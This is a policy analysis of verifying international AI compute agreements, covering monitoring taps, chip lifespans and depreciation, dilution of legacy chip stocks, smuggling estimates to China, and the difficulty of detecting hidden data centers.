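All of these methods need the owner's consent, because the equipment goes into the owner's building and often onto their cables. Inspectors need access to install it and to return for spot checks. They also have to know that the building exists, so they would miss chips in an undeclared one.

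The monitoring equipment also needs guarding. Cankaya doesn't expect seals alone to stop a capable state in the near future. The draft calls for continuous monitoring of the building's perimeter, the cabling of the taps, the people who enter, and the devices they touch. Sensors would detect radio signals and sound, which a server could use to send data past the taps. Power lines could also carry hidden signals, which filters would have to block.

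Cankaya doesn't think these leaks can be reduced to zero, and aims to keep them below a few kilobits per second. At one kilobit per second, leaking a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years. A short message, such as the result of a secret calculation, could still get through.

Unlike a licence in firmware, a tap can't switch off a chip. If the owner cuts the cable, the hashes stop arriving and the verifier knows something is wrong, but the chips keep working. The system is meant to catch a state that tries to cheat secretly. To stay undetected, such a state has to fool every layer of monitoring every time it cheats.

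The verifier also needs a fair way to deal with false alarms. If one honest check in 10,000 failed for technical reasons, a verifier that made 3,000 checks a day would get a false alarm about every three days. If it accused the prover each time, the agreement would soon collapse, but if it ignored the alarms, the prover could pass off cheating as a malfunction. Cankaya wants the parties to test the system for typical errors and agree in advance on how to investigate alarms.

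### When it could be ready

Each of the six layers of verification that Baker and colleagues propose could in principle check compliance largely on its own:

- security features in the chips
- network taps
- sensors for power and other physical signals
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence.

The layers that rely on people could start soonest because they need little new technology. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors and Google's paper on Gemini lists 1,254, so a secret project of that size would have many possible whistleblowers. A state might reduce this risk by using a small, loyal team, and automation could make such teams more capable.

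Baker and colleagues don't say when the technical layers will be ready, but they expect that states could probably get around taps, sensors and chip features until researchers make substantial progress. Unsolved problems include working out from network traffic exactly what a cluster ran, and building closed clusters that both sides can secure. The funding they found in 2025 was small for the task. FlexHEG research was granted $4.1 million in 2024, and another $2 million to $10 million had been announced for chip-based mechanisms.

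Some parts of the system have progressed since then. Cankaya's 2026 draft mentions early experiments with memory checks by the engineering company Amodo Design. It also describes an automated inspector, based on Anthropic's Claude, that used data such as power and temperature to judge whether a job was training and how large the model was. But nobody had yet built a header-cleaning gateway in fixed circuits, as a treaty would probably require, or shown that a timing check can distinguish one server's memory from another's. Nobody had built the complete system either, so no outside team had been able to attack it.

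*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest estimate of timing. It concludes that states could not verify rules on data-center computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. One way to do it would be to combine special-purpose verification hardware in data centers with a separate data center that both sides have checked and that can analyse secret data. The estimate allows for some unfavourable developments, such as AI training that spreads easily across many small sites.

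Cankaya wants installation to take weeks or months. That target excludes the research and testing that have to come first, so it is compatible with the five-year figure. If a serious effort began in January 2027 and took the full five years, the equipment would be ready in early 2032. States that signed an agreement before then could begin with whistleblower programmes, inspectors and coarse power measurements, and add taps as they became reliable.

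## How fast old chips leave service

Reliable monitoring equipment might not be ready until the early 2030s, so it is tempting to wait. Chips wear out and faster ones replace them. An agreement could concentrate on new chips and ignore the old ones until they stopped mattering. Whether this works depends on how long a chip lasts, and people who argue about that may mean any of five things:

- how long the chip runs before it fails
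- how long its owner can make money by running it
- over how many years the owner's accountants write off its price
- how long after its release companies still train leading models on it
- how long it makes up a large share of the world's AI computing power.

A chip's service life varies widely depending on how it is measured. A company can stop training its best models on a chip after four years, write it off after six, and still have customers for it after nine. A violator could keep using the chip for as long as it worked.

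### How often chips fail

The best public data on failures comes from very large clusters. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 model on 16,384 H100s, and Epoch AI counts 268 GPU-related failures over 54 days of training. That is about one failure per 3,300 GPU-days, or one per GPU every nine years. Shilov, in *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short*, counts only the 220 faults in the GPUs and their memory. That comes to about 9% of the GPUs per year and 27% over three years, though Shilov thinks failures probably become more common after the first year.

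A fault that interrupts a training run doesn't necessarily destroy the chip, so Epoch AI treats the nine-year figure as a lower bound on average life.

Titan, a US supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019, had 18,688 Nvidia GPUs and averaged one failure per GPU every 2.9 years, but many of the GPUs lasted much longer. Goedecke's *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* looks at the GPUs in the bottom section of Titan's cabinets, where the cold air came in. More than 95% of them survived three years. After six years, over 90% of the lowest GPUs in that section were still working, as were over 60% of those higher up in it. The failure rate is probably higher than these survival figures suggest because a failure needn't be permanent, and because the survival figures cover only the best-cooled GPUs. Titan's successor, Summit, ran more than 27,000 V100s from 2018 to 2024, and Goedecke found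 no sign that its operators had to buy a second set.

Newer chips run hotter and might be less reliable. *GPU Useful Life*, a collection of research notes, cites an analyst's estimate that 15% of Blackwell GPUs have to go back to the manufacturer. It classes these as early failures that testing can catch, so the estimate is little help in predicting how long the other 85% will last. It also cites a Meta study of 24,000 A100s over 11 months, in which individual GPUs rarely failed even though they were busy more than 80% of the time.

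In early 2025, Epoch AI estimated how much of the computing power Nvidia had sold was still working. It assumed that chips last five years on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 years, which means that about two-thirds fail between 3.5 and 6.5 years after they enter service. When it assumed an average life of nine years instead, the working total was roughly 4 × 10²¹ operations per second. With three years, the total was roughly 3 × 10²¹, only about a quarter lower. The difference was small because Nvidia had sold most of the computing power so recently that few of the chips had had time to fail.

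### The claim that GPUs last one to three years

A much shorter estimate has circulated since October 2024, when an anonymous investor who posts as Tech Fund published a screenshot quoting an unnamed "GenAI principal architect" at Alphabet, Google's parent company. The architect said that a GPU in constant heavy use would last three years at most. Shilov repeated the figure in Tom's Hardware but said the site couldn't verify who the architect was.

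Goedecke suspects the quotation came from Tegus, a company that pays industry insiders for interviews. People who sound informed and confident get more of this work, so they have an incentive to give firm answers to questions they aren't sure about. A Google spokesperson called the comments inaccurate, according to Network World's *Do data center CPUs have shorter lifespans?* Google rents out Nvidia GPUs, so it has a commercial reason to deny that they wear out quickly. But Network World also noted that no customers had reported early failures, and it treated the claim as speculation.

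A year later, Kshirsagar, who directs a technology policy clinic at Princeton University, wrote in *Lifespan of AI Chips* that technical analyses had "converged" on one to three years. The article's only source for physical wear is the same unnamed architect.

The claim also conflicts with what happened to the A100. Nvidia started selling it in 2020, and if heavily used GPUs lasted at most three years, nearly all the A100s sold before 2023 would have failed by now. In February 2026, the head of Amazon's cloud business said that it had never retired an A100 server and that its A100s were sold out, according to Fintool's *AWS CEO Matt Garman* (2026). Goedecke points out that Amazon might have replaced failed A100s from a stock of unused ones. Even so, Amazon would have had difficulty hiding such a high failure rate from customers.

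### When a chip stops paying for itself

Kshirsagar has a better argument about obsolescence. Nvidia's GB200, which uses Blackwell chips, answers users' questions four to five times as fast as an H100, so an owner may want to replace a working H100. Similarly, according to Goedecke, Titan could have kept running, but its operators preferred to spend their money and effort on Summit.

Many data centers can't get more electricity, and each new generation of chips does more work per watt. In Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (December 2025), Kshirsagar argued that an owner therefore eventually loses money by giving an old chip power that a new one could use. Rental prices at the time seemed to support this view. The price of an H100 had fallen from more than $8 an hour to $2.10, and an A100 rented for $1.35. Kshirsagar predicted that once Blackwell chips were plentiful, running H100s where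 power was short would become "untenable at any rental price."

H100 rents rose instead, reaching $3.28 an hour by September 7, 2026, 22% more than a month earlier, according to *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026). Companies that couldn't get enough Blackwell and Rubin chips were reportedly renting H100s. The price is volatile and hard to measure. In mid-October, one index of actual deals stood at $2.74, while the typical advertised price was $3.53, according to *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (EconoTimes, 2026). Both are well above the $2.10 of December 2025, but the three figures come from different indexes.

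The A100 has also stayed in demand. In August 2026, CoreWeave, an American company that rents out Nvidia GPUs, disclosed a contract for A100s that runs into 2029, nine years after the chip's release. Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* also reports that when the contract for a batch of H100s expired, CoreWeave immediately rented them to a new customer at 95% of the original price. A signed contract is better evidence than a forecast, though CoreWeave has an interest in telling investors that its old chips are valuable.

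Old chips keep running because they rent for much more than their electricity costs. An H100 draws 700 watts, or about 1.4 kilowatts with its share of the data center's other equipment. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, its electricity costs roughly 14 cents an hour. It rents for $2.74 an hour, so the rent could fall by 90% and still cover the electricity, though not staff and repairs.

An owner with a fixed amount of power has more reason to replace old chips, because newer ones earn more per watt. In September, a B200 drew about 1,000 watts and rented for $6.75 an hour, while the H100 earned $4.69 an hour per kilowatt of chip power. Switching would have brought in 44% more rent from the same power, but the owner would have had to buy B200s, which were scarce. The gap will widen with later generations. *GPU Useful Life* estimates that each generation does three to four times as much work per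 watt as the one before, so a chip two generations old does only a ninth to a sixteenth as much work per watt as the latest.

Better software helps old chips compete. *What happens to old AI chips?* (Ma, 2025) cites an estimate by the research firm Alpine Macro that newer software has made the A100 two to three times as fast as it was at launch. The firm also said that Google was still fully using TPUs seven to eight years old, and that a larger number of old chips can replace the newest ones for answering users' questions.

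How long a chip stays profitable to run depends heavily on how many new chips its owner can buy. In 2026 a shortage kept H100s in demand. An agreement that restricted new chips would also keep old chips in demand, so owners would run them for longer than they do now.

When an owner retires a chip, it may move to another owner. Alpine Macro expects the black market to keep supplying China with chips it can't buy legally. A government running a secret project wouldn't need to make a profit, so it could keep using old chips despite their higher electricity costs.

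### What depreciation schedules measure

Companies depreciate chips, which means they spread the price of each chip over the years they expect to use it. A $30,000 H100 adds $5,000 a year to a company's costs over six years, or $10,000 a year over three. The longer schedule makes profits look higher in the first three years, although the company has spent the same amount.

Amazon extended its depreciation schedule for servers from three years to four in January 2020, according to SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation* (2025). The cloud businesses of Google and Microsoft also extended theirs, and theCUBE Research found that all three companies used six years by 2023. They made these changes before the huge spending on AI chips, so the six-year schedule reflects experience with ordinary servers. In 2025 Amazon shortened the schedule for some of its AI hardware to five years, citing "an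 increased pace of technology development", according to Blockworks' *The useful lives of machines*. Meta uses 5.5 years, and smaller cloud companies use four to six.

In November 2025, Michael Burry, an investor known for predicting the 2008 housing collapse, accused the big technology companies of stretching these schedules to inflate their profits. He expected the chips to be obsolete in two or three years and estimated that the companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, replied that A100s sold six years earlier were still running at full utilization.

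Market results so far support Kress. Azeem Azhar, an analyst cited by Blockworks, found that AI computing outside China brought in $25 billion in the first quarter of 2026, more than the $21 billion the industry recorded in depreciation. These figures cover only one quarter, when most of the chips were still new. If demand collapses in 2028, Burry could still prove right about the profits.

Who is right hardly matters for an agreement on AI. A depreciation schedule is a forecast of how long a chip will be worth keeping, and writing a chip off does not change how well it works. If Burry is right, turnover could even make a violation cheaper, because owners would sell working chips at a loss and a violator could buy them.

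### How long a chip trains leading models

Epoch AI measured how long companies keep using a chip design to train frontier models, which it defines as models that were among the ten largest at publication, by the computing used to train them. For each design, it counted the time from the chip's release to the publication of the last known frontier model trained on it. For the five designs from Nvidia's V100 onward, the median was 3.9 years and the range was 2.3 to 4.5 years. Seven older designs had a median of 2.6 years, but companies trained far fewer models on each of them.

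Five designs is a small sample, and Epoch AI left out any design that had trained a frontier model in the previous seven months, since it might do so again. That excluded two of the 14 designs in the data and could make the median too low, because the designs used the longest are the most likely to still be in use. But developers often publish a model weeks or months after they finish training it, which makes the measured period slightly too long. Epoch AI also couldn't identify the chips behind some models, and in nine cases knowing the chip might have changed the results.

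A chip's time at the frontier is counted from the release of its design, so a chip sold late in its generation has less of that time left. Nvidia made A100s until 2024, according to Goedecke, and by then the design was about four years old. But newer designs sold just before a cut-off date would have most of their frontier years ahead of them. If Nvidia's Feynman chips, due in 2028, lack agreed verification features, then going by the median, companies would train frontier models on them until about 2032.

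Companies replaced older chips because they could buy better ones, but the old chips can still train in their sixth year whatever they could train in their first. This matters if an agreement sets a fixed threshold, such as the 10²⁶ operations in the American reporting rule of 2023. At 40% of peak speed, 100,000 H100s would perform about three times that number in 90 days. In 2030, a model of that size might be far from the frontier, but the same chips could be used to violate such an agreement as easily as when they were new.

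Developers still train smaller models on older chips. Among all the models Epoch AI considers notable, the longest gap between a recent chip's release and its last known use was 6.5 years.

### How new sales dilute the old stock

The best argument for waiting is that chip designers sell so much more computing power each year that the existing stock soon becomes a small share of the total. The amount sold has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Growth was faster in 2023, when companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and Epoch AI estimates that quarterly sales grew roughly sixfold that year. There are some signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips.

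Suppose that sales have grown 2.5-fold every year, that designers sold 100 units of computing power in the year before the cut-off date, and that no chip ever leaves service. Dividing by 2.5 for each earlier year gives sales of 40, 16, 6.4 and so on. Total sales are then 100 ÷ (1 − 0.4), or about 167 units, and the last year accounts for 60% of them.

After the cut-off date, every new chip carries the agreed features:

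- In the first year designers sell 250 units. The total is 417, and the legacy stock is 167 of them, or 40%.
- In the second year they sell 625 units. The total is 1,042, and the legacy share is 16%.
- In the third year they sell 1,563 units. The total is 2,604, and the legacy share is 6.4%.

The total grows 2.5-fold each year while the legacy stock stays the same size, so its share after *t* years is 1 ÷ 2.5ᵗ.

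The model roughly matches recent history. The world's stock of AI computing power tripled during 2025, so chips sold before 2025 made up about a third of it by the end of the year, compared with 40% in the model. In the model, 84% of computing power is less than two years old. Epoch AI likewise expects chips shipped in the last two years to make up a large majority of the stock, even if chips last forever.

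Old chips' share of the world's capacity shrinks even faster for running AI agents, which depends more on memory and on communication between chips. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. The chips that existed at the start of the year would therefore provide 22% of the capacity for agents and 38% of the raw computing power by the end of it.

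Anyone worried about a rival's relative strength can take some comfort from these numbers. If a government hid its entire legacy stock three years after the cut-off date and used it to race ahead, it would be competing with other developers who had far more computing power. (This assumes that the other developers may use all of theirs, and an agreement might forbid that.)

### Adding retirement

So far, chips in the model last forever. Retirement rates of 9% and 20% a year cover a plausible range. The rate would be 9% if every fault in Meta's cluster permanently disabled a GPU. At 20%, the average chip would last five years, which roughly matches companies' depreciation schedules and Epoch AI's main assumption.

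If a share *s* of chips survives each year, the legacy share after *t* years is (*s* ÷ 2.5)ᵗ. If 9% of chips are retired each year, *s* is 0.91, so the legacy share after one year is 0.91 ÷ 2.5, or 36%.

| Years after the cut-off date | Legacy share, no retirement | Legacy share, 9% retire each year | Legacy share, 20% retire each year | Legacy chips still working at 9% | Legacy chips still working at 20% |
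|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 36% | 32% | 91% | 80% |
| 2 | 16% | 13% | 10% | 83% | 64% |
| 3 | 6.4% | 4.8% | 3.3% | 75% | 51% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 62% | 33% |

While sales are growing this fast, retirement has little effect on the legacy share. Without any retirement, the share falls by almost 94 percentage points in three years, and retiring 20% of chips a year lowers it by about three more points.

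The last two columns matter more for a fixed threshold. If the cut-off date were the end of 2026, the legacy stock would equal about 53 million H100s. Five years later, 33 million H100-equivalents would still be working if chips retired at the lower rate, and 17 million if they retired at the higher one. Either figure is more than a hundred times the roughly 100,000 that a leading developer used for its largest training runs a few years ago.

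If 20% of the remaining chips left service each year, it would take 28 years for 53 million H100-equivalents to shrink to 100,000. The decline would probably be faster, because chips fail more often as they age. If chips last five years on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 years, as Epoch AI assumes, it would take about nine years. On that assumption, an agreement that relied on old chips failing would have to wait until the mid-2030s, even with a cut-off date at the end of 2026.

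### A smaller share of a larger total

An older generation's share of installed computing power can fall without any of its chips leaving service, because newer chips add to the total. Epoch AI estimated in early 2025 that Nvidia's Ampere generation provided 87% of the computing power of the company's installed chips at the end of 2022 and 21% two years later. Over the same two years, the computing power of the Ampere chips in service rose slightly, from 7.4 × 10²⁰ to 8.2 × 10²⁰ operations per second, because Nvidia was still selling them.

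The legacy share is useful for judging whether a cheat could overtake everyone else, but not whether it could train a forbidden model. That depends on how many working chips the cheat can hide, and new chips elsewhere don't reduce that number.

### The cost of a later cut-off date

Delaying the cut-off date enlarges the legacy stock, because chips without verification features keep being added until that date. Growth after the cut-off only reduces the legacy stock's share of the total. Each year of delay multiplies the legacy stock by 2.5, as the next table shows. The table starts from the 53 million H100-equivalents expected at the end of 2026 and ignores retirement.

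| Cut-off date | Legacy stock (H100-equivalents) | Legacy share at the end of 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2026 | 53 million | 6.4% |
| End of 2027 | 132 million | 16% |
| End of 2028 | 331 million | 40% |
| End of 2029 | 828 million | 100% |

A cut-off date at the end of 2026 is no longer realistic for features that need a new die. If work starts in January 2027, chips with built-in counters are estimated to go on sale between mid-2028 and early 2031. The legacy stock will be about 210 million H100-equivalents if they arrive at the early end of that range, and about 2 billion at the late end. Sales may well grow more slowly before then, since factories and power stations take years to build, but slower growth would also mean that legacy chips' share of the total falls more slowly afterwards.

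Governments could avoid some of this by accepting simpler features at first, like location checks and licensing firmware, which today's chips may be able to run. The cut-off date for those features could then come years earlier, and chips sold afterwards would have them from the start.

### If an agreement limits chip production

Fast dilution depends on chip makers selling more computing power every year, which an agreement meant to slow AI development might not allow. The next table again ignores retirement, and assumes that sales grew 2.5-fold a year until the cut-off date and then changed.

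| Yearly sales after the cut-off date | Legacy share after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep growing 2.5-fold | 40% | 16% | 6.4% |
| Grow 1.5-fold | 53% | 31% | 19% |
| Stay at the last year's level | 63% | 45% | 36% |
| Fall to half that level and stay there | 77% | 63% | 53% |
| Stop | 100% | 100% | 100% |

*Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* suggests banning only chips without the security mechanisms. If governments did this before chips with the mechanisms were ready, the situation in the last row could arise without a general ban on chips. The legacy stock would stop growing at once, which is a large benefit. But until the new chips arrived, the old ones would provide all the world's AI computing power, and their owners would have good reason to keep them in repair because they could not replace them.

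Chip lifetimes matter much more if a limit holds sales at the last year's level than if sales grow. Under the limit, the legacy share would take 24 years to fall to 6.4% if no chips retired, about 12 years if 9% retired each year, and seven and a half if 20% did. With sales growing 2.5-fold a year, it would take three years or less at any of these retirement rates.

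## Old chips that no one declares

A chip can be retrofitted only if someone presents it. An owner who intends to break an agreement will hold some chips back, so the risk depends on how many chips could go undeclared and how few are needed for a violation.

### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI has the best public data on chip ownership. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten use it to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to a named company. They attribute 1.12 million of the remaining 4.5 million to China and 3.36 million to a mixed group of "other" owners.

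The units described as chips are almost certainly H100-equivalents. According to Epoch AI, the five biggest owners held 71% of the total at the end of 2025, which would be 14.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI puts CoreWeave at about 0.85 million and xAI, now part of SpaceX, at about 0.55 million. The seven companies' holdings add up to 15.7 million, the same as the traced figure.

Epoch AI's "other" category of owners covers neoclouds such as Nebius and Lambda, projects backed by governments outside the United States, businesses that run their own servers, and national laboratories. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of this group too, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. They treat that as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

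The estimate is very rough. In April 2026, Epoch AI reported that it had overstated the "other" category by around a million H100-equivalents, which is as large as the whole unexplained remainder, because it hadn't properly subtracted the chips of Oracle, one of the five biggest owners.

Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal which building it is in. In November 2025, Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centers covered about 15% of the AI computing power that chip makers had delivered, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. Liang later put the figure at 27%. The companies know where the rest is and could tell inspectors, but under a treaty their own government may want to hide something. Koopmanschap and Barten don't cover how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

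### Chips diverted to China

Smuggling cases are the best evidence of how many chips can go missing from the records. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about 3% of the world's stock. Most of these chips seem to have gone through server makers or small Asian cloud companies, so the ownership count probably includes them under "other", where they would make up about a fifth of the category.

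Epoch AI estimated smuggling from both the export and import ends of the trade. At the export end, it added up the cases in indictments and press investigations, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced this total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived. It then assumed that only about a quarter of such smuggling comes to light, and scaled the result up to 530,000. That assumption draws on detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%), and Epoch AI allows for anything from 10% to 80%.

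At the Chinese end, Epoch AI multiplied the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024 it assumed 38 to 150 dealers, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. With an allowance for chips that bypass the dealers, this method gave 700,000 for the two years. The published estimate blends the two results.

Other estimates are lower but overlap with this one. CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, and estimated from these and press reports that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips in 2024. ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025 combined. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites over 450,000 chips for the same period. These estimates are not fully independent, so their similarity is weaker evidence that they are accurate. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS estimate, and Epoch AI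 borrowed some of CNAS's assumptions about dealers.

A single case can also change the total a lot. In late 2025, at the US government's request, Nvidia audited Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, and could find only about 86,000 of them. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports that two of the eight data-center operators Nvidia said it had visited denied having Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of the chips after visiting more warehouses, and Megaspeed denies smuggling.

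If Nvidia is right, the total in Epoch AI's list of cases falls by 111,000 H100-equivalents, or almost 40%. Although Nvidia had its own sales records and the US government's support, outsiders still can't tell a year later whether 50,000 chips are where they should be.

Customs records are more independent evidence. According to Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. In the largest American smuggling case, prosecutors accuse people linked to the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers. Epoch AI estimates that these contained 80,000 chips, or about $31,000 per chip. At that price, the $3.2 billion gap in the customs records represents about 100,000 chips that went through Malaysia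 alone.

Authorities have identified much smaller amounts. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren cites $510 million in diverted servers from the Supermicro case and $160 million in exports and attempted exports from another case. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) describes a seizure that would come to about 390 chips at the same price.

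### The figure of 1.5 gigawatts

*Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, November 2026) gives a larger estimate of more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips that had ended up in China, not counting the weaker models that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. The figure comes from a private model at SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks the production and destination of AI chips.

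How many chips 1.5 gigawatts could power depends on how much each one draws. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* implies 1,000 watts per GPU, which is probably too low. Epoch AI estimates that an H100 draws 1,472 watts, including its share of the server and network equipment, and that a B200 draws 2,080. At those rates, 1.5 gigawatts would power about 1 million H100s, or 720,000 B200s with the computing power of 1.8 million H100s.

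SemiAnalysis has published some of its evidence in *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), which points out that China reports 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending to China. Some mismatch is normal, because China records where a product was made and Taiwan records where it was shipped. If a Taiwanese server goes to Malaysia and then to China, China counts it as Taiwanese, but Taiwan counts it as an export to Malaysia.

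The mismatch therefore shows that servers reach China through other countries, but not that they contain restricted chips, because ordinary servers fall into the same customs category. Prices are a better clue, since the servers that came through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, far more than an ordinary server. Nanos and colleagues put the value of this trade at $11 billion or more in 2026.

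At $31,000 per chip, $11 billion would buy about 350,000 chips. If half of them were Blackwells, they would draw about 0.6 gigawatts. The chips in Epoch AI's central estimate for 2024 and 2025 would draw about 0.7 gigawatts more, for a total of about 1.3 gigawatts.

That is close enough to make SemiAnalysis's figure plausible, but it doesn't confirm it. The calculation could be too high, because part of the $11 billion may have paid for ordinary servers, or for H200s, which the US government has allowed Nvidia to sell to China since December 2025. (Grunewald estimates that about 40,000 of those have arrived.) It could also be too low, because it leaves out chips re-exported from the United States, which Nanos and colleagues believe are the largest source.

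The Chinese government could probably find and declare many smuggled chips if it wanted to, because the buyers know where they are and reselling restricted chips is legal in China. But a verifier who relied only on sellers' records would have the wrong location for at least a few hundred thousand chips, and perhaps well over a million.

### How many chips a violation needs

Suppose an agreement forbids training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations. At 40% of peak speed, an H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, or about 6.3 × 10²¹ in six months. A run of 10²⁶ operations would therefore take about 16,000 H100s for six months. Koopmanschap and Barten assume that 10,000 H100s need 10 megawatts, so the site would draw about 16 megawatts. (With Epoch AI's power figures, it would be 24 megawatts for H100s and 13 for B200s with the same total computing power.)

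Sixteen thousand chips is only 0.08% of the world's stock of 20.2 million, and 2.4% of Epoch AI's central estimate for smuggled chips. Even the low end of that estimate, 290,000, would be enough for 18 such runs at the same time. A violator willing to take a year could use 8,000 H100s instead.

The limit could be much higher or lower than 10²⁶. The next table combines this calculation with the limits that Koopmanschap and Barten found in proposals for international agreements.

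| Operations in the training run | H100s needed for six months | Power | Where this limit appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ | 160,000 | 160 MW | Ban in two proposals |
| 10²⁶ | 16,000 | 16 MW | Reporting rule in the 2023 US executive order |
| 10²⁵ | 1,600 | 1.6 MW | Ban in one proposal |
| 10²⁴ | 160 | 0.16 MW | Ban in the draft treaty on superintelligence |

Developers keep finding better algorithms that reach the same capability with less computing, so an agreement meant to prevent a dangerous capability has to keep lowering its threshold. Koopmanschap and Barten don't estimate how fast the computing needed falls, so I use two invented rates to show the effect. If it halves every year, a capability that takes 16,000 H100s now will take 2,000 in three years and 500 in five. If it falls by two-thirds every year, the capability will take about 600 in three years and 65 in five.

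At either rate of progress, the number of chips required for a violation falls faster than old chips leave service. Suppose someone hides 16,000 H100s and 20% of the remaining ones fail each year. After three years, about 8,200 still work. At the slower rate of progress, that is four times as many as would then be required for the violation.

If a rule forbids running a model, one server with eight GPUs, drawing about 12 kilowatts, may be enough to break it. The traffic gateway's designers assumed 2,000 tokens per second for each Hopper GPU. At that rate, 250 GPUs could run 10,000 copies of a model at 50 tokens per second each. A very large model would need more chips, but the servers wouldn't need to be in the same place, because separate copies don't have to exchange data.

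The violator would also need a copy of the model. A hidden server is therefore less of a threat to an agreement that lets existing AI services keep running, as the draft treaty does, than to one that bans a model already in circulation.

### Why detection fails first

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks:

- stopping monitored chips from being used for violations
- getting all new chips into monitored facilities
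- finding hidden chips.

For each task, they look for the enforcement breaking point, the threshold at which a policy stops working. They conclude that as the threshold falls, finding hidden chips is the first task to become infeasible.

Monitoring a known chip is no harder when a violation needs fewer chips. Inspectors check each chip individually, and as a last resort they can cut the power to the whole building. New chips come from so few factories that the parties could track every one or halt production. Monitoring known chips and tracking new ones both cost more as the number of chips needed for a violation falls, since more owners have enough to break the rules. But hidden chips become harder to find, because a smaller site gives off weaker signals and looks more like an ordinary building.

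This ranking is less certain for old chips. Koopmanschap and Barten are confident about monitored chips on the assumption that the agreement covers only accelerators with built-in security. They mention that equipment around the chip might make up for missing built-in security, but leave open whether it would work in every case. If it doesn't, inspectors could lose the ability to verify some declared old chips before they lose the ability to find hidden ones, and would have to keep those declared chips switched off.

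Satellites can search for hidden sites without the owner's cooperation. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this method reliable for sites above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100s, because they need cooling equipment that is unusual for such small buildings. At 1 megawatt, the equipment is similar to what hospitals and hotels use, and at 100 kilowatts nothing distinctive is visible from outside.

Electricity records also become less useful for finding smaller data centers. In 2023, researchers estimated that the world had 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. A load of 0.1 megawatts is also typical of mid-sized businesses, of which there are millions.

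The 16-megawatt site in the example is above the satellite line, but a 40% reduction in the computing needed would put it below.

The evidence for the line is thin, because it comes from one analysis of satellite images, in which software found every data center above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But the line also depends on nobody trying to hide the building. If somebody is, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think the largest would be hard to hide.

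If the parties track every new chip, the hidden stock can't grow, so inspectors only need to find the chips that were already hidden when the agreement began.

### Several weak signals together

A violator has to escape every method of detection at once. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* makes this argument about a secret network of many small sites, which satellites would have trouble finding. At the start of the agreement, the parties would locate and track a very large share of existing chips, leaving few to hide. The network would need tens of thousands of sites, and technicians would have to set up and maintain each one in person. Any technician could report the network, and the treaty would protect and reward those who did. The parties could also demand challenge inspections of suspicious sites.

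Smuggling cases show how sales records and power data can be used together. A Bangkok company called OBON reportedly received at least $2.5 billion worth of servers. Grunewald points out that these would need over 100 megawatts, while all of Thailand's data centers together have a capacity of only a few hundred. The two figures together suggest that many of the servers went elsewhere, though neither is suspicious by itself.

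Outsiders have also learned a lot from other records. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) used Chinese government records, trade data and company records to identify three likely routes for chips into China, one of them through universities. Bloomberg traced a rack of Nvidia's GB300 chips at a Chinese data center to the server maker Gigabyte, according to *Restricted NVIDIA chips were installed at a Chinese data center* (Bonifacic, 2026). Outsiders can also use satellite images to check companies' claims about known sites. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* found that images of data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Tennessee didn't always match the companies' announcements.

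Investigators working under an agreement would have better access, including chip makers' full sales records and the right to inspect buildings. They would also have to be faster, because many smuggling cases became public long after the chips had moved, and a hidden cluster of 16,000 H100s could finish its training run in six months.

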